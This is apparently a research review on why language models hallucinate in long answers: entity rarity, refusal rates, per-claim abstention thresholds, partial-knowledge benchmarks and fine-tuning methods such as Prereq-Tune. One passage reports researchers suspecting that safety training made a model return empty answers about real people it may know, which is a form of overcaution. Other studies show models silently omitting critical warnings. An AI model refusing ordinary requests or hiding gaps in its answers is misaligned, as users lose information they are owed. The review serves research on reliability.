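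Some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers follows from the definition, since the researchers selected these errors because they rely on the name. They acknowledge this for the attention results. They also found the same resemblance without using attention, by changing the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt. The refusal results are harder to attribute to the definition, because they show that training failed to separate the two groups.

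It is less clear how this fits with the probes that scored 0.90 on long text. Many of their prompts concerned famous people and landmark court cases, where associated hallucinations should be relatively common. But even for the most popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common as associated ones, and a probe can score well by catching mostly the unassociated ones. The long-text probes also had much more training data and could be applied after the model had written the detail. Nobody seems to have sorted the errors in long answers into associated and unassociated hallucinations, which would show whether the roughly 30% that the probes miss are mainly associated.

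The distinction affects which errors in Elling's biography abstention training could remove. The model gives a different year of birth each time, which suggests that it has no strong association for the year. If it always named the city where she works as her birthplace, that would probably be an associated hallucination. A model trained to decline short questions might learn to withhold the year but still state the birthplace confidently in short or long answers.

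### The missing test in paragraphs

Only the probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* have been tested on long answers, and they detect doubtful details rather than familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues, Anthropic, and Brzezinka studied known-entity signals using questions or single sentences. Cheang and colleagues used sentence openings that resemble the point in a biography just before a fact, but no paragraph precedes them. They leave long-form text to future work.

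No experiment published in 2026 or earlier seems to have changed a known-entity direction while a model was writing a paragraph. Making Elling's name seem less familiar could lead the model to refuse to write the biography, or to hedge more of its claims. But the same change reduces attention to the name, so the model might instead recall fewer correct facts and fill the gaps with invented ones. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would need to count correct, hedged and wrong claims separately, and to apply the change both when the model reads the request and at each later mention of her name.

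## How the rarity of an entity predicts errors and abstention

Reading a known-entity signal requires access to a model's activations. Most studies of long answers instead use public data to estimate how often an entity appeared in the training text, then compare common entities with rare ones. Rarity could affect both how often a model makes false claims about an entity and how often it declines to say anything about it. Nearly every study reports errors by rarity, but few report abstentions, which abstention training is meant to change.

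### Early results, 2023 and 2024

Min and colleagues drew the 183 people in their hand-labelled biographies about equally from five levels of frequency. They measured frequency by a person's mentions in Wikipedia or the views of their page, whichever was larger, and the levels ranged from below 100 to above 100,000. ChatGPT's factual precision dropped from 80% for the most frequent people to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI's precision fell by half, even though it could search the web.

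Gaps in Wikipedia explain little of this drop. When the researchers checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare people against the whole web, they found support for only three.

FActScore reports refusal rates only for each model as a whole: 14.2% for ChatGPT, 9.3% for PerplexityAI and 0.5% for InstructGPT. ChatGPT refused to write about 26 people. If all 26 were in the rarest group, it refused about 70% of that group; if they were spread evenly across groups, it refused about 14% of it. Because the FActScore metric excludes refusals, the 16% score covers only the rarest people that ChatGPT wrote about.

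In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models for a paragraph about each of 7,917 entities from real chatbot conversations. About half of the entities had no Wikipedia page. The researchers measured rarity by the perplexity of the name, which is high when a model assigns the name a low probability. Models without web search scored much lower on rarer names. A response scored 1 if every claim was correct and 0 if any claim was wrong or the model refused, so the lower scores could have come from more errors, more refusals or both.

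Zhao and colleagues' other figures suggest that models did refuse more often on harder entities. The five models with the highest precision all answered for 5,891 entities, and on those GPT-3.5 had a precision of 93.7%. Its precision on everything it answered was 88.8%, which implies about 73% on the entities that at least one of the other four models declined. GPT-3.5 therefore made more mistakes on the entities that the more cautious models declined, though most of its claims about them were still right. They don't report whether these were the rarest entities.

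### How measures of rarity mislead

Page views measure how many people read about something, not how much text about it a model has seen. They also depend on the language. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, found that English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters.

Counting an entity's statements in Wikidata avoids this dependence on readers, but the count reflects how much structured data people have entered. Wikidata lists more than 426,000 rivers, and fewer than one in ten has an English Wikipedia page. Braslavski and colleagues suspect bulk imports from another database explain the difference.

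Perplexity can be used to estimate rarity for entities without a Wikipedia page, but it measures how probable the name is rather than how rare the entity is. An obscure man called John Smith would therefore look common. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested seven open models on entities that don't exist, so their true frequency is zero, yet perplexity would rank some of their names as common. The models invented answers somewhat more often when the name had a higher log-probability (correlation 0.19).

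Shared names are a problem for every measure. English Wikipedia lists eight Colorado Rivers, and a model may describe the famous one when the question is about another. Shared names are more common among rarer entities.

Searching the training text is more direct, when researchers have it. *It's All Training* (2026) did this for 600 Wikipedia entities that its model's training data had not deliberately covered. The model refused less often when the entity's title appeared in the training text, but still refused 59% of the time. A comparison model, OLMoE, also refused less often on those entities, at 2%. A mention in the training text is therefore partly a sign that an entity is well known.

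These measures all describe the entity, but a biography depends on particular facts. Marta Elling's page views don't measure how often the training text mentioned her prize. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models' wrong answers tend to be more familiar entities than the correct ones. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between scientists and found that errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. It attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular institution, award or field.

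Combining measures helps only to a limited extent. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, estimated an entity's popularity from seven statistics, including page views, article length and Wikidata statements. They weighted these by how well models had done on other questions and added an estimate of how hard the requested details were. The resulting difficulty score correlated only at −0.40 with models' actual scores.

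### Errors in newer models

Braslavski and colleagues built the RiDiC dataset, which has 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They sorted each class by page views and divided it into three tiers that each received a third of the views. The popular tier for rivers has only 81 members. The table shows factual precision in English, checked against each entity's own Wikipedia page.

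| | Popular | Middle | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, Llama-3-8B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Rivers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Rivers, GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Disasters, Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Disasters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Disasters, GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Cars, Llama-3-8B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Cars, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Cars, GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

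Precision was 1.7 to 2.3 times as high for popular entities as for rare ones in the two small models, and 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in GPT-5. Adding Wikipedia search results to the evidence roughly halved GPT-5's gaps, but mainly by lowering its scores for popular entities. The extra text may just have made the checker less accurate.

The models wrote almost as much about rare entities as about popular ones. GPT-5 made 30.0 claims per popular river, about 8 of them unsupported, and 27.2 per rare river, about 14 of them unsupported. The paper gives no refusal rates, but frequent refusals would have lowered the average claim counts considerably, unless the researchers left refusals out.

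A separate check of river lengths suggests that GPT-5 did omit some doubtful facts. Llama gave a length for all 81 popular rivers with a length in Wikidata, and GPT-5 gave one for 76 of them (94%). Among rare rivers with a length in Wikidata, Qwen gave one for 507 and GPT-5 for 420, so GPT-5 covered at most 83% of them. GPT-5's typical error on the rare rivers was 99 km, compared with 223 km for Llama and 256 km for Qwen. This is only weak evidence of omission, because the automatic search for lengths may have missed some.

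In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity, or to return an empty list if they didn't know the entity. They measured popularity by Wikidata statements and tested 200 entities at each level. Recall is the share of facts in a reference collection that the model's list covered. All figures are percentages.

| | 10–19 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more |
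|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 76 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24 | 29 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51 | 51 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26 | 28 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 8 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 covered much less about the less popular entities, but its precision hardly fell, as if it left out facts it didn't know instead of inventing replacements. The prompt may have helped, because it said that lists for less popular subjects could be as short as five or ten facts. DeepSeek's precision fell by 12 points between the most popular group and the other two. Scout's precision stayed flat because it was already low. Scout gave few facts, and only about half of them were supported even for the most popular entities.

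These curves are flatter than RiDiC's, perhaps because the instructions allowed models to stop early. The benchmark also excluded entities with a short Wikipedia article or fewer than ten Wikidata statements, so even its least popular group isn't very obscure.

### How often models decline

An older study of short-form questions did separate errors from abstention. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) asked models roughly 18,000 questions and told them to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. Like RiDiC, the benchmark has three tiers with equal shares of total popularity. It measures popularity by views or votes where available, and otherwise by the amount of recorded information. The figures are percentages.

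| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, popular | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 37 |
| GPT-4, middle | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 37 |
| GPT-4, rare | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 46 |
| Llama 2 70B, popular | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 65 |
| Llama 2 70B, middle | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 71 |
| Llama 2 70B, rare | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 86 |

As entities got rarer, GPT-4's answers were less often correct, but it declined so many more questions that it gave fewer wrong answers in total. Llama 2 also became less accurate, but it declined about as often in every tier, so its wrong answers increased.

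The evidence from long answers is less complete. Robertson and colleagues asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words that included three named details, and told them to say so if they didn't know the entity well enough. Refusal rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for the small open model GPT-oss-20b, but the paper doesn't report them by popularity.

Besides rarity, refusals also depend on reasoning effort and the type of entity. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of 500 entities at low reasoning effort and only 15 at high effort, while its precision fell from 85% to 77%. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training made it reluctant to discuss people. If so, an empty list doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows nothing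 about the person. This matters especially for transfer tests, which often rely on biographies.

### Do false claims gather in the middle?

Given the known-entity signal, whole-answer refusals might be most common for the rarest entities, whose names the model does not recognise. False claims would then persist for entities in the middle range, such as Elling, where the model recognises the name but not the details. No study seems to have measured this directly for long answers.

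The part about refusals holds for some models. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 78 of 100 made-up entities, but for only 10% to 18% of 1,000 real ones. Scout did the reverse, returning them for only 9 of the made-up entities but at least 28% of the real ones, so unfamiliar names alone don't explain its empty lists.

Like the Polish models in Brzezinka's study, larger models can recognise an entity and still get its details wrong. Robertson and colleagues found that 8% of the overviews GPT-5 attempted didn't match the entity's description. In the remaining overviews, 24% of the requested details were wrong or missing.

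It is much less clear that false claims peak for entities of middling popularity. In RiDiC, unsupported claims were most numerous in the rare tier. But RiDiC only includes rivers with reasonably full Wikipedia articles, which are about 4% of the rivers in Wikidata. Its "rare" rivers include the Yare in England, which a model may well recognise, so they could belong in the middle of a wider scale. GPT-4's wrong answers to short questions were most common for popular entities. They peaked in the middle tier only for films, at 16.9%, compared with 14.8% for popular films and 14.7% for rare ones. The errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to familiar associations could also move the peak towards famous people.

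To test this directly, researchers could ask a model for biographies of several hundred people at each level of rarity, from celebrities to people with a few mentions online, plus some invented names. For each level, they would report the share of requests refused and the average number of false claims per request, counting a refusal as zero. They could also ask short questions about each person and sort people by how many the model answers correctly, which is a more relevant measure than page views.

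### Choosing whom to ask about

The mix of people in a test can determine its result. Suppose a model writes 20 claims per biography, and short-form training teaches it only to refuse when it doesn't recognise the name. It never learns to withhold a single claim. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

| People | False claims per request, before | Refused after training | False claims per request, after | Change |
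|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Partly known, like Elling | 8 | 10% | 7.2 | −10% |
| Obscure | 16 | 95% | 0.8 | −95% |

Measured transfer would range from none in a test with only famous people to almost complete in a test with only obscure people. An equal mix would show a 64% drop in false claims, even though the model still makes eight of them in every biography it writes of someone like Elling. Researchers would have to report results for each group separately to notice this.

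*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that long-form tests often use well-documented topics, and that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact without web search. A test with so few errors leaves very little for abstention training to improve.

Adding obscure people is hard because scoring claims about them requires evidence. Braslavski and colleagues left out the shortest Wikipedia articles for this reason, and acknowledge that this favours popular entities. Invented people avoid the problem because any specific claim about them is false, but they can only show whether a model refuses when it should, not whether it would keep Elling's employer and leave out her year of birth.

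## Answers the model knows only in part

If a model knows some facts about Marta Elling but not others, the best biography includes some claims and leaves out the rest. The calculation for a short question still works if the model makes it separately for each claim.

### A threshold for each claim

Suppose a true claim gains g points, a false one loses l points and silence scores 0. Stating a claim that has probability p of being true earns pg − (1 − p)l points on average. This is positive when

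p > l/(g + l).

With g = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 at l = 1 and 0.75 at l = 3, the same as for short questions. But the loss can vary within one answer. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong birthplace, so a model should be surer of the dose before stating it.

Suppose a model could make ten claims, six with a 90% chance of being true and four with a 20% chance. The table shows the average results with g = 1.

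| Policy | True claims | False claims | Score at l = 1 | Score at l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State all ten | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | −5.2 |
| Refuse the whole request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State the six likely claims | 5.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Stating only the six likely claims is the best policy for any l between 0.25 and 9. If l is lower, the model should state the unlikely claims too, and if l is higher, it should state none.

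A model that has learned only to answer or decline whole questions must choose between the first two rows. It states everything at l = 1, which earns half the best score, and refuses at l = 3, which earns nothing. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the model would still compare an average probability of 0.62 with one threshold. In general, if v is a claim's expected score, the best whole-answer policy earns max(0, Σv), while deciding claim by claim earns Σ max(0, v). Deciding claim by claim earns more whenever some claims have positive expected scores and others have negative ones.

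A more flexible threshold doesn't remove this limit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains a model to adapt to a confidence target stated in the prompt, which an earlier method failed to do. But the model uses the target to decide whether to answer or abstain. On the ten claims, it would only learn more precisely when to switch from the first row to the second.

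### Saying something less specific

A model that doubts "Elling was born in 1953" could write "Elling was born in the 1950s" instead. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) automated this choice in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each a confidence score. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions, with omitting the claim as the last option. It keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a threshold, then rewrites the answer from the resulting claims.

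A reader learns less from a vaguer claim. Goren and colleagues measure a claim's information by counting the people in Wikidata whom it fits. On their scale from 0 to 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. If the gain g shrank in the same proportion, the threshold at l = 1 would rise from 0.5 to nearly 0.6, so the vaguer claim would need to be somewhat more probable to be worth making. Their method, however, applies the same threshold to every version of a claim.

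One study tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on FActScore biographies and LongFact questions. It plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. Making doubtful claims vaguer, rather than deleting them, reduced the area under this curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact.

These gains come from editing a finished answer. When Goren and colleagues instead told the models to match their level of detail to their certainty while writing, the share of unsupported claims was about 12 percentage points higher than with editing on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact, for the same amount of information. The models apparently made better use of their uncertainty when they were asked about each claim in a separate step. This fits the idea that models often fail to abstain in paragraphs because nothing prompts them to.

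### When silence misleads

The rule gives silence a score of 0, but silence can leave a false impression. If a user asks for a biography that includes Elling's prizes and the answer mentions none, the user may conclude that she never won one. An explicit flag, such as "I don't know which prizes she won", avoids this.

Flagging every fact a model doesn't know about Elling would be absurd, because there is no end to them. Precise statements of doubt can be absurd too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of stating 1/365 certainty about someone's birthday. A reasonable default is to flag doubt about facts the user requested and omit uncertain facts the user didn't request.

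Whether a flag is available also affects how much a model should guess. Suppose silence about a requested fact costs s points. A model that can only state the fact or stay silent should then state it when

p > (l − s)/(g + l).

With g = l = 1 and s = 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the model should name Elling's prize even though it is wrong 60% of the time. If it can say without penalty that it doesn't know the prize, the threshold returns to 0.5. A reward that penalises omissions therefore needs to score admitting a gap higher than leaving it out, or it will encourage guessing.

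The default has an exception for facts that a user needs but wouldn't think to request. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator when it rains. Each question had critical items that the user hadn't asked about, such as the danger of carbon monoxide. With neutral notes about the user in memory, the models left out at least one critical item in 4% to 16% of answers. When the notes said that the user preferred short, simple answers, they did so in 12% to 64% of answers, and 78% to 96% of those incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

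A one-line instruction told the models to keep critical information and to say so if they left details out. In a test with stronger cues for brevity, the instruction cut the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers that omitted an item without saying so from 54% to 5%, but the share that omitted an item at all fell only from 68% to 58%. The models left these items out to suit the user and could usually supply them otherwise, so saying that details were missing was a poor substitute for giving the warning. When a model doesn't know a fact, saying so may be the best it can do. Cahyono's result suggests that models can learn to report gaps without getting much better at filling them, so a test should count reported gaps and filled gaps separately.

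Automatic graders also have trouble detecting when a text leaves something out without saying so. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a panel checked the errors that a model judge had reported and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions. An automated search for a better grading prompt produced one that lists the items to look for, so the grader can check for each possible omission.

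### Claims that depend on one another

Adding up separate scores also assumes that each claim makes sense without the others. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show how this assumption fails in mathematics. In one solution, a filter deleted the second of two expressions for a line's slope but kept the next step, "Setting these equal". Their method uses a language model to map how claims depend on each other, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims supporting it. On mathematics problems, it reached a 90% rate of fully correct and supported answers while retaining at least 80% of the original claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) uses similar maps for scientific text.

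Rubin-Toles and colleagues think that treating claims as independent may be appropriate for biographies, which is often but not always true. Suppose the model names Elling's prize, with a 40% chance of being right, and then gives the year she won it. If the prize is right, the year is right 90% of the time, and if the prize is wrong, so is the year. The year then has only a 36% chance of being right, and stating it scores −0.28 on average at g = l = 1. But if the model judges the year as though the prize it has already named were correct, the year looks 90% likely to be right and stating it appears to score +0.8 on average, so one wrong guess can lead the model to make several others.

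Claims can also share a hidden cause of error. If the model has confused Elling with another hydrologist, all six of its likely claims could be false. The average score would stay the same as long as each claim still had a 90% chance of being true, but some readers would get an almost perfect biography and others a useless one.

### When the prompt covers part of the question

Several tests of partly answerable questions put the relevant knowledge in the prompt, so researchers know which parts a model can answer. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Mohammadi wrote five scenarios about immigration, education and software, each with a three-part question. One question is whether an applicant's overseas degree qualifies them for a course, what English test score they need and whether an average of 70% is enough.

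Each scenario has six versions of the reference material. Three cover a single part, one covers the first two parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers all three. The 30 cases contain 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Incomplete versions are meant to include a trap, a tempting conclusion about an uncovered part. For example, the material might say that an applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, without saying what the payment buys. A model might then conclude that healthcare is free for all of them.

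A judge model gives each part one of six verdicts:

- a covered part answered from the material alone
- a covered part answered with an unsupported claim added
- a covered part left unanswered
- an uncovered part correctly withheld, whether by silence or an explicit flag
- an uncovered part filled with a claim
- a refusal on safety or policy grounds

A hedge doesn't cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as filling the gap.

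Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling five answers per case. A second version of the prompt also told the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover part of the question. The table shows the results from two judges, both Claude models. "Handled correctly" means the model answered from the material alone or correctly withheld an answer. All figures are percentages.

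| Model and prompt | Gaps filled, Haiku 4.5 judging | Gaps filled, Sonnet 5.5 judging | Handled correctly, Haiku 4.5 judging | Handled correctly, Sonnet 5.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no instruction | 71 | 85 | 54 | 30 |
| Llama, no instruction | 90 | 93 | 44 | 32 |
| Haiku, with instruction | 0 | 2 | 99 | 90 |
| Llama, with instruction | 6 | 9 | 87 | 81 |

The instruction removed nearly all the gap-filling, although Llama also withheld 7% of the parts it could have answered. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material, for example by changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5".

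Without the instruction, whether the two models differed depended on the judge. With Haiku 4.5 as judge, the share of parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher for Haiku than for Llama (95% interval 1 to 19). With Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, it was 2 points lower for Haiku (95% interval −11 to 8). Sonnet found many more unsupported additions than Haiku did, especially in Haiku's answers. Haiku may have favoured its own writing, but Mohammadi notes that the two models also write differently, so the data can't show whether it did.

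People find these additions hard to judge as well. Mohammadi's blind labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts before the rubric had a verdict for the additions, but on only 18 of 30 afterwards. With clearer rules and a new sample, agreement was 20 of 30 for Haiku and 22 of 30 for Sonnet. RAGAS, a standard measure of whether an answer stays within its source, did worse in one respect because it lowers the score for sentences such as "I don't have that information", which the source doesn't contain. It gave less than full marks even to the five responses that Mohammadi judged free of unsupported claims.

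This small pilot tests knowledge supplied in the prompt, not knowledge stored in the model. A model can compare the question with a short text and find what is missing, but it has no such text to consult for Elling's year of birth. The difference may be large. Llama 3.1 8B filled only 6% of the gaps when told to admit them. The slightly older Llama-3-8B hardly ever admitted its gaps in *UNCLE*'s long answers, although only Mohammadi's scoring accepts silence about a gap. Small models can evidently mix answers and admissions in one response when the prompt shows where the knowledge ends, but finding that boundary in their own memory seems to be much harder.

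Partly answerable questions can be difficult for models even when they have the sources. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), five models working from supplied passages scored 0.61 to 0.65 on partly answerable questions, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 on fully answerable ones.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests how models answer when the user isn't authorised to see some of the relevant documents. In one of its 72 tasks, the visible documents support a cautious purchase of a company, but a hidden annex reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. The recommendation can therefore be wrong even if every visible claim is true. The main measure is how often, on tasks with missing evidence, a model gives an answer that looks complete and doesn't correctly report the gap. In early tests on the business purchases, this rate was 29% for a Claude Haiku model, 5% for GPT-4o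 and zero for three other models. The Haiku model's rate was zero on compliance audits, so its caution depended on the task. As in Mohammadi's test, the missing knowledge is outside the prompt rather than missing from the model's memory. In the purchase example, one visible document even mentions that restricted material exists.

### Partial knowledge without sources

Tests that rely on the model's memory are rarer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions for which reliable sources give conflicting answers, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Kimi K3 did best of the 32 models tested. It gave every verified answer to 52.4% of the questions, only some of them to 45.3%, and either a wrong answer or no verified answer to 2.4%. A conventional test that accepted any one verified answer would miss most of these gaps.

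The scores don't show why an answer was missing. A model that gives one date may never have learned the other, or may have learned it and left it out. A model that can't recall the second date also gets no extra credit for warning that sources disagree.

*UNCLE*'s multi-part requests are closer to the biography problem, but the benchmark scores an omitted fact the same as a wrong one. No published test of stored knowledge seems to score flags, silent omissions and false claims separately for each requested fact.

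## Fine-tuning data matched to what the model knows

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to invent details such as Marta Elling's year of birth. People who write example answers know the facts or look them up, so their answers include details the model has never learned. Training on those details teaches the model to state things it doesn't know.

### How true answers teach guessing

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training a model to answer "When was John Estes born?" with 1987. If the model has learned nothing about Estes, it can't recall the year, but training still makes it more likely to answer 1987. After many such examples, the model learns to give any plausible birth year for people it has learned nothing about.

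Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a testable prediction. Because the model can't connect an unfamiliar question to its particular answer, the best it can do is to find one distribution of responses, P, that minimises the total loss L over all the unfamiliar examples:

P* = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the response attached to example i. In supervised fine-tuning, P* is simply the mix of responses in those examples. If a quarter of them say "I don't know" and the rest give a name, the model's best blind guess is to decline a quarter of the time and name someone otherwise. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

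They tested this with Llama 2 7B, changing only the responses attached to unfamiliar examples. On multiple-choice questions, they made the correct answer to every unfamiliar training example either B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the answers were instead spread evenly over A to D, the predictions moved towards an even spread.

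One experiment on TriviaQA measured how unfamiliar a question was by how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong. A model trained only on correct answers guessed, and was wrong more often as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, declined more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but these weren't matched to unfamiliar questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

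Another explanation is that fine-tuning causes hallucinations by making the model forget, as new facts interfere with facts it already had (Kaplan et al., 2026). Forgetting may well contribute, but it wouldn't explain why the wrong answers drifted towards B and C.

Training on unfamiliar facts also makes longer answers less accurate. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on detailed human-written answers about niche subjects. When they used the full dataset instead of 10% of it, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. Removing the claims the model was unsure of from the training data reversed the trend, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers less helpful.

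### What "I don't know" examples predict for paragraphs

If the answer to every unfamiliar training example is "I don't know", the model should decline to answer unfamiliar questions. It might also refuse to write a biography of an entirely unfamiliar person. But Elling is partly familiar, and Kang and colleagues say their account covers only entirely unfamiliar examples. They also drew their test questions from the same distribution as the training questions, so the experiments don't show whether a model trained to abstain on short questions would also abstain within a paragraph.

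A model's training data usually includes paragraphs as well as short answers. If those paragraphs state facts the model doesn't know, it could learn to decline unfamiliar short questions but still guess when writing at length. That would fit the *UNCLE* results, in which Llama seemed to learn a separate behaviour for each format.

An experiment by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, supports this idea. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same instruction data. Every version had 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses, but the model already knew a different share of the factual claims in each version's other responses. They then asked each fine-tuned model for 500 biographies.

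| Training claims the model knew | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

With the same number of refusals in training, the model refused 214 biographies in one case and 13 in another. Refusal examples apparently have little effect on biographies if the other training answers assert unknown facts. The size of the effect is uncertain because the responses also differed somewhat in length and Becker and colleagues tested only one model.

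Later training can also weaken abstention that a model has already learned. *Don't Make It Up* (2025) reports that conventional fine-tuning can shift a model's activations enough to damage its ability to express ignorance.

### Reward models that guess

Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward model to score each answer. They chose this over relabeling paragraphs because each one would need a new version that kept the familiar facts and omitted the rest. A reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, so it too makes blind guesses about unfamiliar material. If the unfamiliar answers in its training data mostly have high scores, it will give high scores to invented claims.

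They therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on answers from the same base model, Llama 2 7B. Its answers on unfamiliar topics contain many mistakes, so those examples mostly get low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which has broader knowledge. Each correct fact added 2 points to an answer's training score, and each incorrect one subtracted 3.

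With the conservative reward model, the share of true facts was 64% in biographies and 80% in plot summaries of books and films. It was 53% and 54% with the standard reward model, and 47% and 45% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the conservative reward model led to at least as many true facts and far fewer false ones. It also made the model less specific on less familiar subjects. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a yellow dog and its owner, while the conservative version said only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

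This result may depend on the answers being very short. Liu and colleagues report that the original model made only 2.7 claims per answer. In their own version of the method, Llama-3-8B made about 21 claims per biography with 33.2% precision, barely above the 32.7% from supervised fine-tuning.

### Teaching the facts first

Prereq-Tune, Liu and colleagues' method, removes the reason to guess by teaching the model the facts before the task. Training has two stages, each with its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. The first adapter learns the facts in the training biographies from many paraphrased statements. The researchers then freeze it and train a second adapter to write the biographies. This stage can reward recalling the facts because the model has already learned them. In normal use, only the second adapter remains, so the model has to rely on what it learned in its original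 training.

The people in the training data can be fictitious. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent biographies, then trained several fact adapters on different subsets of the facts. One might be trained only on Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only on the birthplace. The request for a biography stays the same, but the target biography contains only the facts the current fact adapter was trained on. The writing adapter therefore learns to include known facts and omit the others.

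The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. For short questions, Prereq-Tune used a mix of real and fictitious data and only one version of the facts.

| Training | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Medical precision | Short questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 20.8 | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Real examples the model knows, or about popular subjects | 15.4 | 41.2% | 65.9% | 45.3% |
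| Prereq-Tune's data, without the first stage | 20.6 | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 16.0 | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The third row is the clearest evidence for the mechanism in long text. When the model learned to write biographies of invented people without first learning the facts, its precision on real people fell to less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. When it learned the facts in a first stage, the same data gave the best result. Prereq-Tune's biographies were shorter than those from ordinary fine-tuning, but it also did best when Liu and colleagues compared models that made similar numbers of claims.

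The researchers also tested whether the writing adapter uses stored facts. They trained two new fact adapters on conflicting information about the same fictitious people. With either one attached, the model gave that adapter's version about 95% of the time.

An extension of Prereq-Tune leaves some facts untaught and changes the answers that depend on them to "I don't know". It answered 54.9% of known questions correctly, against 53.2% for ordinary abstention training, and refused 85.6% of unknown ones, against 85.3%. Another version adds "I think it might be" for facts taught only weakly. Liu and colleagues tested both versions only on short questions.

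SynTra, an earlier method that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduced invented content in summaries by training models on a synthetic task. However, Liu and colleagues point out that SynTra improves consistency with evidence in the prompt, which is different from recalling facts from memory.

### Giving the model a token for rejection

SEAL keeps the unfamiliar facts in the training data but reduces the pressure to learn them. In Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the model's vocabulary gains a special reject token. Normally, the training target gives the correct next fragment a probability of 1. SEAL moves part of that probability, α, to the reject token when the model prefers a different fragment:

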